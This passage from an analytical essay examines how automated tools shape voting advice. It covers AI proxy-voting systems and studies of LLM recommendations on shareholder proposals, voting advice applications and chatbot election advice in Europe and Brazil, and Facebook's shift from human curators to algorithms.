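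The executive order gave managers another reason to leave the advisers, even if their advice was sound. Trump told the SEC to examine whether managers who follow the same adviser might count as a group of shareholders acting together, which can bring extra disclosure duties. He also told it to examine whether taking advice on social and environmental factors breaches a manager's duty to its clients. A manager that uses its own tool avoids at least the first problem.

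In August, the Justice Department withdrew a letter about ISS that it had issued in 1987. In September, the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, which for decades has required companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting papers they send out. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave the matter to state law and each company's governing documents. If the SEC abolishes the rule, some of the most contested proposals may never come to a vote, and it will matter less who or what would have judged them.

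At the start of December the SEC issued its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. It confirmed that an asset manager may agree with a client not to vote at all, to abstain or to vote only on certain matters, if the manager fully discloses the arrangement and the client consents. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two further options. In mirror voting, a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. In pass-through voting, the fund's own investors state their preferences or choose a policy.

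Some of these options avoid the judgment more completely than AI does. If the other shareholders split 60 to 40, a mirroring fund splits its shares the same way and leaves the balance unchanged. But mirroring still has consequences, because a fund that would have opposed the proposal gives up the chance to defeat it. Under the default rule in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, abstaining works like voting against most proposals, because they need a majority of the shares present at the meeting.

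A manager that does vote remains responsible for how it votes. The SEC says the manager should investigate enough to be reasonably confident that its votes do not rest on "materially inaccurate or incomplete information". On 3 December the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, repeated that managers answer for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, and urged them not to rely too heavily on any single source of advice (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). The duty to investigate comes with the authority to vote, so a manager could hardly escape it by using software. This removes one attraction of automation, which is that managers could blame the software for their votes.

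The guidance gives less help to the company in Sadowsky's example, because the manager owes its duty to its clients, not to a board whose chair the system has confused with somebody else or to the shareholder who filed a proposal. Both can complain, but the guidance does not give either a right to an answer.

### The 2026 votes

JPMorgan's votes should be the best evidence of whether the change made a difference. American funds report their votes to the SEC every year, and JPMorgan posts a voting record on its website, so a researcher could compare its votes in 2026 with those in 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

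A simple comparison with the previous year's votes would mislead, because the ballots changed so much. Shareholders submitted 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to figures Almazora cites from Broadridge, a voting-services company. Morningstar, a research firm that counts only governance and sustainability proposals that came to a vote, found 331 in the year to June, a fall of 34 percent. In November 2025, the SEC had stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving proposals off the ballot. Average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9 percent, as Randall (2026) reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*.

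Support can rise in this way without any investor changing its mind. Suppose a manager backs 20 of 100 proposals one year. The next year, companies leave out 34 that the manager would have opposed, so it backs 20 of 66 and its rate of support rises from 20 to about 30 percent. If companies left out the proposals most likely to pass, the rate would fall.

An earlier trend also complicates the comparison. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) reports that the largest asset managers had already increased their support for company management in 2025, before Proxy IQ became public. If JPMorgan sided with boards more often in 2026, it may have been following the same trend as its competitors. A fairer test would compare its votes on near-identical proposals at the same company in both years, under an unchanged guideline. If the vote still changed, the tool would be a plausible cause, though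 a portfolio manager's change of mind or new facts about the company could also explain it.

Without a study of that kind, the lack of accusations against Proxy IQ means little. The loudest critics of proxy advisers were conservatives and business leaders, including Dimon, and JPMorgan had done what they wanted. The people most likely to object are those whose proposals lose JPMorgan's support, and they would have to find a pattern in its votes and then show that the tool caused it. Meanwhile, in his December speech, eleven months after JPMorgan's exit, Atkins was still complaining that a small group of proxy advisers had too much influence over companies whose shares they do not own.

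## Do AI voting recommendations to shareholders have a slant?

Two language models can give opposite recommendations on most of the same shareholder proposals. In *Beyond Bias*, Lee and Souther (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 5,185 proposals from American company meetings held between 2009 and 2021. Each model received the proposal, the filer's supporting statement and the board's reply, and had to answer "For" or "Against". They report that Llama answered "For" on 87 percent of the proposals and Qwen3 on 8 percent.

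An asset manager who picked one of these models for its price or speed would also be choosing whether to favor filers or boards, perhaps without knowing it. Outsiders can't run this test on JPMorgan's Proxy IQ, but the results for other models show how much voting recommendations can depend on the model, the guideline and the goal.

### What a guideline changes

Lee and Souther used Llama for their main test and Qwen3 as a check. They told Llama that it was an analyst at a proxy advisory firm. For 4,566 of the proposals, they also gave it the ISS guideline in force that year, with ISS's name removed. They switched off random sampling so that the same prompt always produced the same vote.

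Showing Llama ISS's published guideline did not increase its agreement with ISS on the 4,566 proposals that had one. Llama agreed with ISS on 75.6 percent of these proposals before it saw the guideline and 75.0 percent afterwards. Lee and Souther conclude that the guideline improved agreement, but they compare the 75.0 percent with 71.7 percent, Llama's agreement without guidelines on a larger set of proposals. That set includes 619 proposals with no published guideline, and Llama and ISS agreed on only 43 percent of those. ISS backed 80 percent of the 4,566 proposals that had a guideline, so a program that always answered "For" would have matched ISS more often than Llama did.

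The guideline still changed many votes. With it, Llama opposed 33 percent of the proposals that ISS opposed, up from 19 percent. But its support for the proposals that ISS supported fell from 90 to 85 percent, so its overall agreement with ISS changed little. Qwen3's votes changed far more, and its agreement with ISS rose from 32 to 66 percent.

| What the model received | Proposals Llama backed | Proposals Qwen3 backed |
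|---|---|---|
| Both sides' statements (5,185 proposals) | 87% | 8% |
| Both sides' statements and the ISS guideline (4,566 proposals) | 82% | 66% |

A shared guideline brought the two models much closer together, though a 15-point gap remained. A written rule therefore seems able to override much of a model's starting position, which bears on the worry that many managers will build their tools on the same few models and then vote alike. A manager who supplies no rule, or a vague one, leaves more of the vote to how the developer trained the model.

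Even the role described in the prompt, which few people would think of as a voting policy, made a difference. When Lee and Souther told Llama that it was a fund manager with a duty to its clients, instead of an analyst at an advisory firm, its support fell from 82 to 77 percent under the same guidelines.

### Unbiased by whose standard?

Lee and Souther call the model an "unbiased proxy advisor", meaning that it has no financial relationship with the companies and applies the stated guidelines. This is a fair reply to critics who suspect ISS of going easy on companies that buy its consulting services. It doesn't address President Trump's complaint, which was about what ISS's policies favour.

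The guidelines in the sample contain many value choices. One rule required ISS to back every proposal to link executives' pay to goals such as social and environmental performance. Another required it to oppose every request for a list of executives and lobbyists who had worked in government, on the grounds that the list would be "burdensome to prepare" and of no use to shareholders. A model that applied both rules perfectly would reproduce ISS's opinion of which requests are worth the burden.

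Where Llama agreed with ISS before it was given the rule, its leaning came from training. It might have memorised old votes, since its training ended years after most of them. Lee and Souther told it to use only information available before each meeting, but that instruction could not remove what it had already learned. As a better check, they removed the names of all organisations from the statements. Agreement with ISS stayed about the same, which suggests that Llama wasn't relying on memorised cases. More likely, it had learned general opinions about corporate governance, some of which ISS helped to form.

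Agreement also varied by subject. Llama and ISS agreed on 62 percent of 265 requests for lobbying reports and 81 percent of 391 requests about political contributions. They agreed on only six of 33 proposals about animal welfare, animal testing and slaughter methods. Lee and Souther see no clear pattern across the major categories, and 33 proposals are too few to establish one. Still, an investor who mainly cares about animals could not take much reassurance from the average agreement of 75 percent.

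### Case-by-case rules and consultants

ISS's own rules became less definite between 2010 and 2021. Among the guidelines that applied to proposals in the sample, the share that called for a "case-by-case" decision rose from 15 to 45 percent. The share of proposals that fell under such a guideline rose by fewer percentage points, from 4 to 27 percent.

One such rule covers proposals that executives keep most of their company shares until they retire. It lists factors to consider, including how many shares the executives already hold and whether the company has "problematic pay practices". Lee and Souther recognise that this flexibility lets ISS fit its advice to each company, as critics of one-size-fits-all voting wanted, but it also allows more subjective judgment. From 2013 on, Llama and ISS agreed on 58 to 70 percent of case-by-case proposals each year. They agreed on nearly all proposals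 that a rule supported or opposed without exceptions.

In 2011, ISS backed only 59 percent of the proposals that its rules apparently told it to support without exception. Lee and Souther read this as ISS contradicting its published policy, though errors in matching proposals to rules could produce the same result. Either way, a model that applies the policy literally is useful for finding cases that ISS should have to explain.

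Lee and Souther compared Llama's recommendations with those of ISS to examine governance consultants, whom companies hire for advice on matters such as dealing with proxy advisers. Boards oppose almost all shareholder proposals, so a company that wants to influence ISS usually wants an "Against" recommendation. At companies that disclosed hiring a consultant, Llama's recommendation was "For" and ISS's was "Against" on 19.9 percent of proposals, compared with 12.3 percent at other companies. A gap of about seven points remained after they allowed for the company, the year and the type of proposal.

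The gap is suggestive, but it doesn't show that ISS acted improperly. Companies rarely name their consultants, so Lee and Souther could not tell whether any of them belonged to ISS. A company that hires a consultant may also argue its case harder, and ISS's analysts may learn things from the company that are missing from the two statements Llama read. Most of the raw difference comes from ISS opposing a larger share of proposals at these companies, 27 percent compared with 19 percent at others. When Lee and Souther repeated the full analysis with Glass Lewis's guidelines and recommendations, the gap shrank to less than one point.

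Lee and Souther also report that Llama's recommendations help to predict how shareholders vote. With ISS's advice and the type of proposal held constant, support was about 1.3 percentage points higher when Llama recommended voting "For". A "For" from ISS was associated with a rise of nearly 20 points. Llama's small gain in predicting votes is not evidence of neutrality, since the holders of most shares can have a slant too. In their summary for ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, Lee and Souther describe the model as a benchmark and say they don't want it to replace proxy advisers.

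### Chatbots and fights over board seats

Many investors will never write a guideline and will simply ask a chatbot. For Kekst CNC's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity how to vote in proxy fights from 2023 to 2025. In a proxy fight, an activist investor puts up candidates against the board's own.

On average, the chatbots backed management 37 percent of the time. ISS had backed management in 56 percent of such contests and Glass Lewis in 55 percent. Management kept every seat in 59 percent of the contests. Gemini backed management least often, at 23 percent, and Perplexity most often, at 41 percent. If the average weights the four chatbots equally, ChatGPT and Claude must also have been close to 41 percent, and only Gemini differed much from the rest.

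The chatbots were slanted towards activists compared with ISS, but nobody has shown that 56 percent is the right level of support for management. The results show a tendency to favour challengers over incumbents, which a board could reasonably object to even if no political party would. This tendency doesn't make the chatbots left-wing or right-wing, because a hedge fund that wants board seats usually complains about the share price.

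The answers were also inconsistent. Estin and colleagues asked each chatbot the same questions at different times and from different places, and the same model changed its vote at least once in 38 percent of contests. Someone who disliked the first answer could have asked again and had a fair chance of getting one they preferred. Lee and Souther avoided this inconsistency by fixing Llama's settings, which ordinary chatbot users can seldom do.

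The contests were already over, so a chatbot that searched the web could find out who had won. If the chatbots had copied the results, they would have backed management much more often than they did. But they could have found news from after the vote, such as a fall in the share price, that made the activist look right. Asking the same questions before a vote would be a better test.

The chatbots were also not independent of the proxy advisers they might replace. They cited the recommendations of ISS and Glass Lewis more often than any other reason, and did so in more than half of their responses. An investor who used a chatbot to avoid these firms would often have received the advisers' opinions second-hand. If the advisers lost their customers and stopped publishing, the chatbots would need another basis for their recommendations.

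Many of the sources the chatbots cited came from the companies and activists in these contests. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources, and leading news outlets only 6 percent. Estin and colleagues suggest testing whether companies and activists should issue more releases to "flood the zone". They have a commercial interest in this idea, because Kekst CNC sells communications advice to people involved in these contests, and its research partner, Five Blocks, manages online reputations. Clients are more likely to pay for help with chatbots if they believe chatbots are both hostile and easy to influence.

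If the finding holds, automation gives some power over the vote to people other than the usual designers, deployers and owners. A company with a large communications budget can fill the web with text that a chatbot will later read, which a small shareholder group mostly can't do. An asset manager can limit this influence by choosing the documents itself, as Lee and Souther did.

### A model that votes for the share price

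Another approach is to give the software a goal and have it work out the votes. *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026) uses the goal of raising the company's value. Its statistical predictor combines three kinds of machine-learning model. The inputs are whether a shareholder or management sponsored the proposal, which of seven broad topics it belongs to, and facts about the company, including its profits, debts and ratings for governance and for environmental and social performance.

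For each proposal, the system predicts how the share price will move over the three days around the vote, beyond what broader market movements would explain. It makes one prediction assuming the proposal passes and another assuming it fails, then recommends the outcome with the higher prediction.

Bakker and colleagues studied only votes that finished within 20 percentage points of the majority threshold. Investors have already priced in a result that everyone expects, so they learn nothing from the vote. Very close votes are also useful because luck largely decides whether the proposal passes. Companies where it barely passes should therefore resemble those where it barely fails, and a difference in their share prices is more likely to come from the vote itself. To imitate real use, the researchers trained the system on earlier years and tested it on 2,053 proposals from 2020 to 2024.

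When the result of a vote matched the system's recommendation, the three-day return was about one percentage point higher than when it didn't. The difference was 1.5 points among the 181 closest votes and about half a point in the full sample, where the statistical evidence was weak. Matching ISS's advice made no reliable difference to the return. Companies where the result matched the system's recommendation also had faster growth in sales and profit margins the following year, but not in return on equity.

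The system opposed 78 percent of all the proposals, so its recommendation usually "matched" the result when a proposal failed. A good baseline would be a rule that opposes every proposal, just as a program that always says "For" is the baseline in Lee and Souther's test.

It backed 12 percent of the shareholder proposals in these close votes, while ISS backed 91 percent and Glass Lewis 69 percent. It recommended voting against requests for political disclosure about 88 percent of the time. But it did not generally side with management either, since it supported only 29 percent of management's own proposals, while shareholders passed 87 percent of them.

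The system never reads the proposal. If two shareholders file proposals on the same broad topic at the same meeting, it has identical information about both proposals and must give both the same answer, even if one asks the company to cut its emissions faster and the other asks it to abandon its targets. An investor who thinks the wording of a request matters would find this hard to accept, however well the system does on average.

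Choosing shareholder value as the goal also puts the system on the same side as Trump's order in the dispute over proxy advisers. Bakker and colleagues accept that investors may have environmental or social goals, and they offer the recommendations as a benchmark for what such goals cost, "not as a prescription for how shareholders should vote". An investor who wants a climate report could use the system this way to see roughly what price the market puts on it.

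Even investors who care only about money could object to measuring value by a three-day price movement, however accurately the AI predicts it. The movement reflects what traders believe, and they may be wrong about a risk that takes twenty years to appear. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company might also vote against a practice that is profitable for one of them but costs the others more.

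### Would AI vendors slant their advice too?

*Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) shows that voting advice could be slanted even if the advisory firm seeks only to maximise its profit. People usually blame the slant on conflicts of interest or on the politics of those who run the firms, but it could arise without either.

In their model, each proposal has a social return *s* and a financial return *r*, which investors can't observe. A fund that puts weight *θ* on social returns values the proposal at *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*r*, and wants to vote for it if the total is above zero. Funds also differ in how much they care about their voting record, represented by *λ*. An adviser sells recommendations based on a single weight, *α*, and charges each fund as much as it will pay. A fund pays most when *α* equals its own *θ*, and funds with a high *λ*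 pay more than funds with a low *λ*.

The adviser therefore earns most by setting *α* to the average weight its customers put on social returns, counting each customer in proportion to its *λ*. Suppose it has three customers with equal holdings. Two put a weight of 0.1 on social returns and have a *λ* of 1. The third puts a weight of 0.7 on them and has a *λ* of 4, because it advertises its votes to attract clients. The best *α* for the adviser is (0.1 + 0.1 + 4 × 0.7) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

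A proposal with a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1 would score 0.5 at a weight of 0.5, so the adviser would recommend voting for it. At a weight of 0.1 it would score −0.7, so two of the three funds would vote against it if they knew the facts. They still follow the advice because it is right for them whenever the social and financial returns have the same sign, and it is better than voting without information.

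Câmara and colleagues call advice biased when it differs from what the majority of shareholders would want. By that definition, the advice in this example is biased, although nobody in it is corrupt or ideological. They think the same mechanism could explain why ISS and Glass Lewis seem to lean towards socially responsible investors, whose funds often use their voting records in marketing. This theory depends on those funds caring most. By the same logic, the slant could reverse if politicians in enough states pressed their pension funds to vote against social proposals.

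When two advisers compete, one serves the more financially minded funds and the other the more socially minded ones. This can move election results either closer to what the majority wants or further from it. Each fund gets advice that matches how it weighs financial against social goals only when there are as many advisers as types of investor.

In the basic model, an adviser can offer only one policy because it must employ a team of specialists to apply each one. AI should make extra policies much cheaper. Brutian and Beigi (2026) say in *AI and the Fiduciary Test*, a paper for Glass Lewis's clients, that from 2027 the firm will replace its standard recommendation with several AI-powered perspectives fitted to clients' own investment philosophies. If that works, a fund with a weight of 0.1 will no longer have to accept advice made for a fund with a weight of 0.7. The slant towards the keenest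 customers should shrink, and customers' disagreements would show openly in their votes.

The customer in this market is the fund, though, and the people whose savings it invests may want it to vote differently. A vendor that depends on the fund's fees has little reason to ask whether they do.

Clients would also take on some of the vendor's judgments. Brutian and Beigi explain that Glass Lewis's experts write the rules for "what the AI is permitted to conclude". They argue that this is safer than asking people to check finished recommendations in the rush of the voting season. Both work for Glass Lewis, which sells such expertise, but Ben Green's findings on human reviewers support their argument. Brutian and Beigi also mention that the meaning of "independent director" differs between Britain, Japan and the United States. A client could choose how much weight to put on an independent board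 and still depend on Glass Lewis to decide which boards are independent.

Câmara and colleagues' theory applies less well to the companies that develop the underlying models. Few people use Llama or Qwen3 to vote shares, so investor demand is unlikely to explain why one backed 87 percent of the proposals and the other 8 percent. A vendor could follow every client's philosophy and still pass on a leaning from the model that no client asked for. It would find out only by running the same proposals through more than one model.

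## Can software tell citizens how to vote without taking sides?

Dutch voters could get automated voting advice as early as 1989, when StemWijzer appeared as a booklet and a diskette. It is now a website, and by its makers' count 9.1 million people used it before the 2023 parliamentary election. StemWijzer is a voting advice application, a tool that matches a citizen's answers on policy statements to the positions of parties or candidates. Such a tool can apply the same rules to every party but can't help them all equally, because any choice of statements or formula moves some parties up the ranking and others down. Chatbots now give the same kind of advice without a published set of statements or formula, and in one test they hardly ever named some parties, even to voters who matched those parties perfectly.

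### How the tools find a match

ProDemos, a non-partisan foundation with some state funding, makes StemWijzer. According to StemWijzer's *Frequently asked questions*, its editors start several months before an election and draft 60 to 70 statements from party platforms, voter surveys and the news. Each party marks whether it agrees, disagrees or takes neither side, and explains why. The editors check the answers against the party's platform, discuss any inconsistencies with the party, and then choose up to 30 statements for the final version.

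StemWijzer's makers leave out statements on which too many parties agree, because those wouldn't help voters choose. They may also leave out topics that platforms seldom mention, because they don't want StemWijzer to put new issues on the political agenda. Both rules make sense for a tool meant to show how parties differ, but a voter whose main worry is something the parties all ignore, or all support, will get advice based on other things.

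In Germany, the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) publishes a similar tool, the Wahl-O-Mat. Marschall and Schrenk describe an editorial workshop in which young voters help write and choose its 38 statements. One statement might be that the government should lower value-added tax. The young voters start with 80 to 100 drafts and get advice from experts, according to *In use millions of times*, an account by 3pc, the firm that designed the site. Political scientists check the parties' answers and ask a party to revise any that don't fit.

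StemWijzer gives a party one point for each answer identical to the user's. The Wahl-O-Mat gives two points for an identical answer, one for a close one, such as "neutral" when the user chose "agree", and none for the opposite answer (bpb, *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat*, 2014). Both tools count a statement double if the user marks it as important.

### One large disagreement or three small ones

Suppose a user and two parties each rate their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The user's answers differ from party A's by 2, 0 and 0 points, and from party B's by 1, 1 and 1. If a tool adds up the differences, A is the closer match, with a total of 2 against B's 3. If it uses straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, B is closer, at √3 ≈ 1.73 against A's √4 = 2.

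In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) compared popular tools and found both methods in use. Smartvote, the main Swiss tool, used straight-line distance in the 2019 and 2023 elections.

| Method | Party A | Party B | First | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the differences | 2 | 3 | A | Wahl-O-Mat |
| Straight-line distance | 2 | 1.73 | B | Smartvote (2019, 2023) |
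| Count identical answers | 2 matches | 0 matches | A | StemWijzer |

Squaring the differences between a voter's answers and a party's makes one large disagreement count more than several small ones. A voter who could never support a party that opposes them outright on abortion might want that. Another voter might forgive one clash if the party agrees with them on everything else, and simply adding the differences would suit them better. Choosing the formula is therefore a value judgment, which the tool's designer usually makes for everybody.

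Designers also have to decide what the points on the scale mean. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, give the example of a statement that a town should build a road. A voter who "strongly agrees" and one who merely "agrees" may want different things, or may want the same road with different intensity. StemWijzer's makers take the second view and offer only "agree", "disagree" and "neither". They argue that people in a democracy vote for or against a proposal, so slight agreement doesn't matter.

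Even when a tool simply adds up the differences between a voter's answers and a candidate's, its results depend on how far apart the designer places the possible answers. Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, examined this choice in the Kandidattest, a Danish tool from the media outlet Altinget and the public broadcaster that matches voters to individual candidates on 29 questions. The tool places "agree" 2 points from "disagree" and 1 point from "strongly agree". Nobody knows whether these distances match how far apart voters consider the answers to be.

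Knudsen and colleagues replaced the second gap with a variable, α. The distance between a voter and a candidate is 2*D* + α*S*, where *D* is the number of questions on which they take opposite sides and *S* is the number on which one of them answers strongly and the other moderately. Suppose party A in the example took the opposite side from the user once, and party B took the user's side on all three questions but more strongly. A's distance is 2 and B's is 3α. If α is 1, A is closer, at 2 to 3. If α is one half, the same answers make B closer, at 1.5 to 2.

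When Knudsen and colleagues raised α from 1 to 2, the best-matching candidate changed for 37.7 percent of simulated voters and the best-matching party for 21.9 percent. Low values of α helped candidates with strong views, and the green party Alternativet gained up to 19.6 percent more recommendations. High values helped moderates, including the Social Democrats. The researchers used simulated voters because Altinget keeps no record of its users' answers. They created them by randomly altering the answers of real candidates, who may have more consistent opinions than ordinary people.

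They also estimated that the choice of α could shift 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark, where a few seats often decide who governs. They call these figures loose upper bounds because the calculation assumes that the same change affects everyone who follows a voting tool's advice, and it counts every switch between parties, even though switches in opposite directions would partly cancel.

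In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used other methods to recalculate matches from the answers real users had given on StemWijzer. A majority of users would have received different advice under another model of how close voters and parties are. According to their conference abstract of the same title, the number of users was in the millions.

The formula also affects how parties should answer if they want to be recommended. Under straight-line distance, a candidate who avoids strong answers is rarely very far from any voter. Berdoz and colleagues calculated what would happen if a single Swiss party softened all its candidates' answers, for example from "yes" to "rather yes". Its candidates would appear among the top recommendations about three times as often on average. They would appear 46 percent more often if the tool added differences instead,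 and 36 percent less often if it counted identical answers. Politools, the non-profit that runs Smartvote, was considering changing the formula when the study came out.

No formula did best on every measure. Counting identical answers gave each party a share of recommendations close to the median of the methods that Berdoz and colleagues tested. But it matched 35.7 percent of voters with the party they said they preferred, while adding up the differences between answers matched 41.8 percent. Neither measure is a neutral standard, because the median depends on which methods the researchers included, and a tool that always confirmed a voter's existing preference would be useless.

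### Which statements make the list

Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009), in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, measured how much a voting tool's recommendations depend on which statements it includes. Political scientists from four universities had prepared 50 statements for a Belgian tool used in the 2007 election, balanced by topic and direction and accepted by the parties. The tool needed only 36 of them. Walgrave and colleagues drew 500,000 different sets of 36 at random and worked out which party each set would recommend to each of 1,000 Belgians who had responded to all 50 statements in a survey.

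The Christian Democrats and their smaller ally came first for 5 percent of respondents with the least favourable set of statements and 32 percent with the most favourable. The Liberals' share ranged from 0.3 to 23 percent. These are the extremes of half a million draws. Judging by the average and the spread, about two-thirds of the sets would have recommended the Christian Democrats to between 12 and 20 percent of respondents, which is still a large range given that experts and parties had already approved the statements.

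An editor who wanted to avoid blame could pick the 36 statements by lottery, but the advice would still favour some parties. The average set recommended the Socialists and their ally to 39 percent of respondents, though these parties won only about 16 percent of the vote in 2007. Belgians may have agreed with the Socialists on policy more than they voted for them, since people also vote on leaders, habit and trust. Or the original 50 statements may have suited the Socialists. Comparing the advice with the election result can't show which explanation is right.

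Advice can also swing from one election to the next. StemWijzer recommended the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats, in 11 percent of cases in 2002, barely 3 percent in 2003 and 15 percent in 2006. Walgrave and colleagues think the statements had probably changed more than the party or the voters. They also cite a finding that only 43 percent of people who used both StemWijzer and its competitor Kieskompas in 2006 got the same advice from the two.

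### Volt's complaint against the Wahl-O-Mat

Walgrave and colleagues report that some critics in Belgium called voting tools a fraud, while supporters said the tools made parties talk about policy instead of personalities. In *De stemwijzer moet geen schoolmeester zijn* ("the voting guide should not be a schoolmaster"), van Raak and Romeijn criticized StemWijzer's role in the 2005 Dutch referendum on a European constitution. About a million people used StemWijzer, and it advised two-thirds of them to vote for the constitution, which Dutch voters then rejected. Slanted statements in the tool may explain the gap, but a voter could also agree with much of a treaty and reject it for a reason the tool didn't cover.

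The best-known legal dispute was over the results page, which let users compare their answers with no more than eight parties at a time. The small party Volt sued over this limit, and in May 2019, days before the European election, a court in Cologne banned the Wahl-O-Mat until the bpb revised it. According to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019), the court held that the limit put smaller and lesser-known parties at a disadvantage and violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities. Volt said it wanted the Wahl-O-Mat improved rather than scrapped.

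Stefan Marschall, a political scientist whose team works on the Wahl-O-Mat, could not follow the court's reasoning. In Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf*, he replied that the tool included every party, preselected none and let users choose which ones to compare. Even if all of that is true, it does not answer Volt's objection. The eight-party limit applied equally to every party but favoured the established ones, because users will probably start with familiar names, while little-known parties gain most from a tool that shows them to people who did not select them.

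Despite such disputes, politicians have reasons to accept the tools. When Dutch politicians tried StemWijzer before the October 2025 election, Habtamu de Hoop of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA said it helped voters see where the real choices lay (Dutch News, 2025). Chris Stoffer, who leads the small orthodox Christian party SGP, called it a valuable guide for people who decide during the campaign. Their parties had supplied their own answers, which anyone could look up.

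### What chatbots recommend

Eight days before that election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot with simulated voters whose views followed the positions of Dutch parties, according to Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots*. It had then compared the chatbots' answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

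Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) identifies the two as the far-right PVV, with about 30 percent, and GroenLinks-PvdA, with about 25 percent. The authority said the two "hoovered up" voters from their respective sides of politics. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) adds that the CDA, the SGP and two other parties were practically invisible, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

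A voting advice application could hardly make that mistake. If a user gives exactly the CDA's answers, the distance to the CDA is zero whether the tool adds the differences or squares them, and no other party can be closer. Although people can reasonably disagree about whether party A or party B is closer to the user in the earlier example, they can't reasonably disagree that a voter who shares all of a party's positions matches that party, at least if policy is all that counts. The Dutch test therefore found errors as well as value choices.

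The errors did not clearly favour the left or the right. The chatbots sent similar numbers of voters to each side, so a general test of left-right bias might have rated them as fairly balanced. The parties that lost were mostly smaller or closer to the centre. According to The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025), the authority said that nobody had biased the chatbots deliberately and that their shortcomings followed from the way they work. One possible cause is that people write more about the PVV and its main opponents than about the SGP, so a model has more text linking voters' complaints to those parties. The test measured only the recommendations, so it can't confirm this.

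A newer model did better in Germany. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 respondents to a German survey and asked it which party each should vote for. For most of them, following the advice would have improved the match between their views and their party's. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that weights each issue by its importance to the voter. It hardly ever recommended the left-wing party Die Linke or its offshoot, the BSW.

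The AfD result depends partly on the formula used for comparison. In the Swiss data, switching matching methods could change how often a tool recommended a party by up to 105 percent. An excess of 50 percent over one formula could therefore also arise between two ordinary voting tools. The choice of formula is harder to use as an explanation for the near-absence of two parties from the advice to 6,022 people. Atkinson and Saproza warn that such biases are "extremely difficult to trace".

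### Brazil's ban on recommendations

Brazil went further than the Dutch authority's warning by making rules. In January 2026 the head of its electoral court, Carmen Lúcia, said that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of the October vote. Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the court approved new rules on AI on 2 March. The rules forbid AI tools to recommend candidates or parties, rank them or give opinions on them, even when a user asks. In April, chatbots were still answering when asked who the best candidate was, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

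A ban appeals to electoral authorities because they can't check millions of private conversations for fairness, and a slant in one popular chatbot could reach far more voters than a slanted newspaper. The Dutch results also suggest that the advice can be plainly wrong. But the German study found that most people would have gained from the advice, and a ban removes the good advice along with the bad. The voters who lose most may be those who would never work through 30 statements on a website.

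A chatbot that refuses to recommend candidates still makes some value choices. If a user asks which candidates want to cut taxes, it has to decide whom to mention, in what order, and whether a vague promise counts. A developer could avoid these choices only by making the chatbot refuse nearly all questions about the election, and then voters would have to look elsewhere for basic facts.

### Whom a losing party can blame

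Volt knew the feature of the Wahl-O-Mat it objected to, the public agency responsible and the change it wanted. Critics of StemWijzer can read its statements and say which ones they find slanted. These tools also have hidden choices. Smartvote broke ties by candidates' surnames, and it explained the numerical weight of an "important" answer on a separate page instead of beside the question. Researchers could still find such details and calculate their effects because Politools and Altinget shared their data and the formulas were fixed.

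The critics of chatbots in these cases were mostly public authorities and researchers. They had no published rule to criticise, but they could show a pattern in the recommendations and name the companies that made the models. The Dutch authority did both, but said the companies had not intended the result. It also objected that how the chatbots worked was "unclear and difficult to verify".

The CDA would have been in a weaker position than Volt if it had gone to court over the chatbots' advice. It could have shown that the chatbots recommended other parties when given the CDA's own positions as a voter's views. But it would have faced several companies instead of one agency, and it could not have told the judge what any of them should change.

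## Did automated moderation end accusations of bias on social platforms?

In May 2016, critics accused Facebook of political bias and blamed the small team of contract workers who curated Trending, a short list of news topics on the site. Former curators told the technology site Gizmodo that their colleagues had kept conservative stories out. Facebook denied it, but in August it dismissed the curators and gave more of the work to an algorithm. Within days, critics were attacking Trending for promoting a false story. Facebook, now called Meta, has since handed much more of its moderation to AI. It first changed the rules that conservatives disliked, so any drop in their complaints is weak evidence about the AI's effect.

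### Curators, then engineers

One algorithm found topics that were unusually popular, a curator checked them and wrote short descriptions, and a second algorithm chose which approved topics each user saw. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Trending News Is A Total Mess*, curators also had separate tools for adding and blocking topics. Their instructions were to favour outlets such as the *New York Times* and avoid others, including the conservative sites Breitbart and The Blaze.

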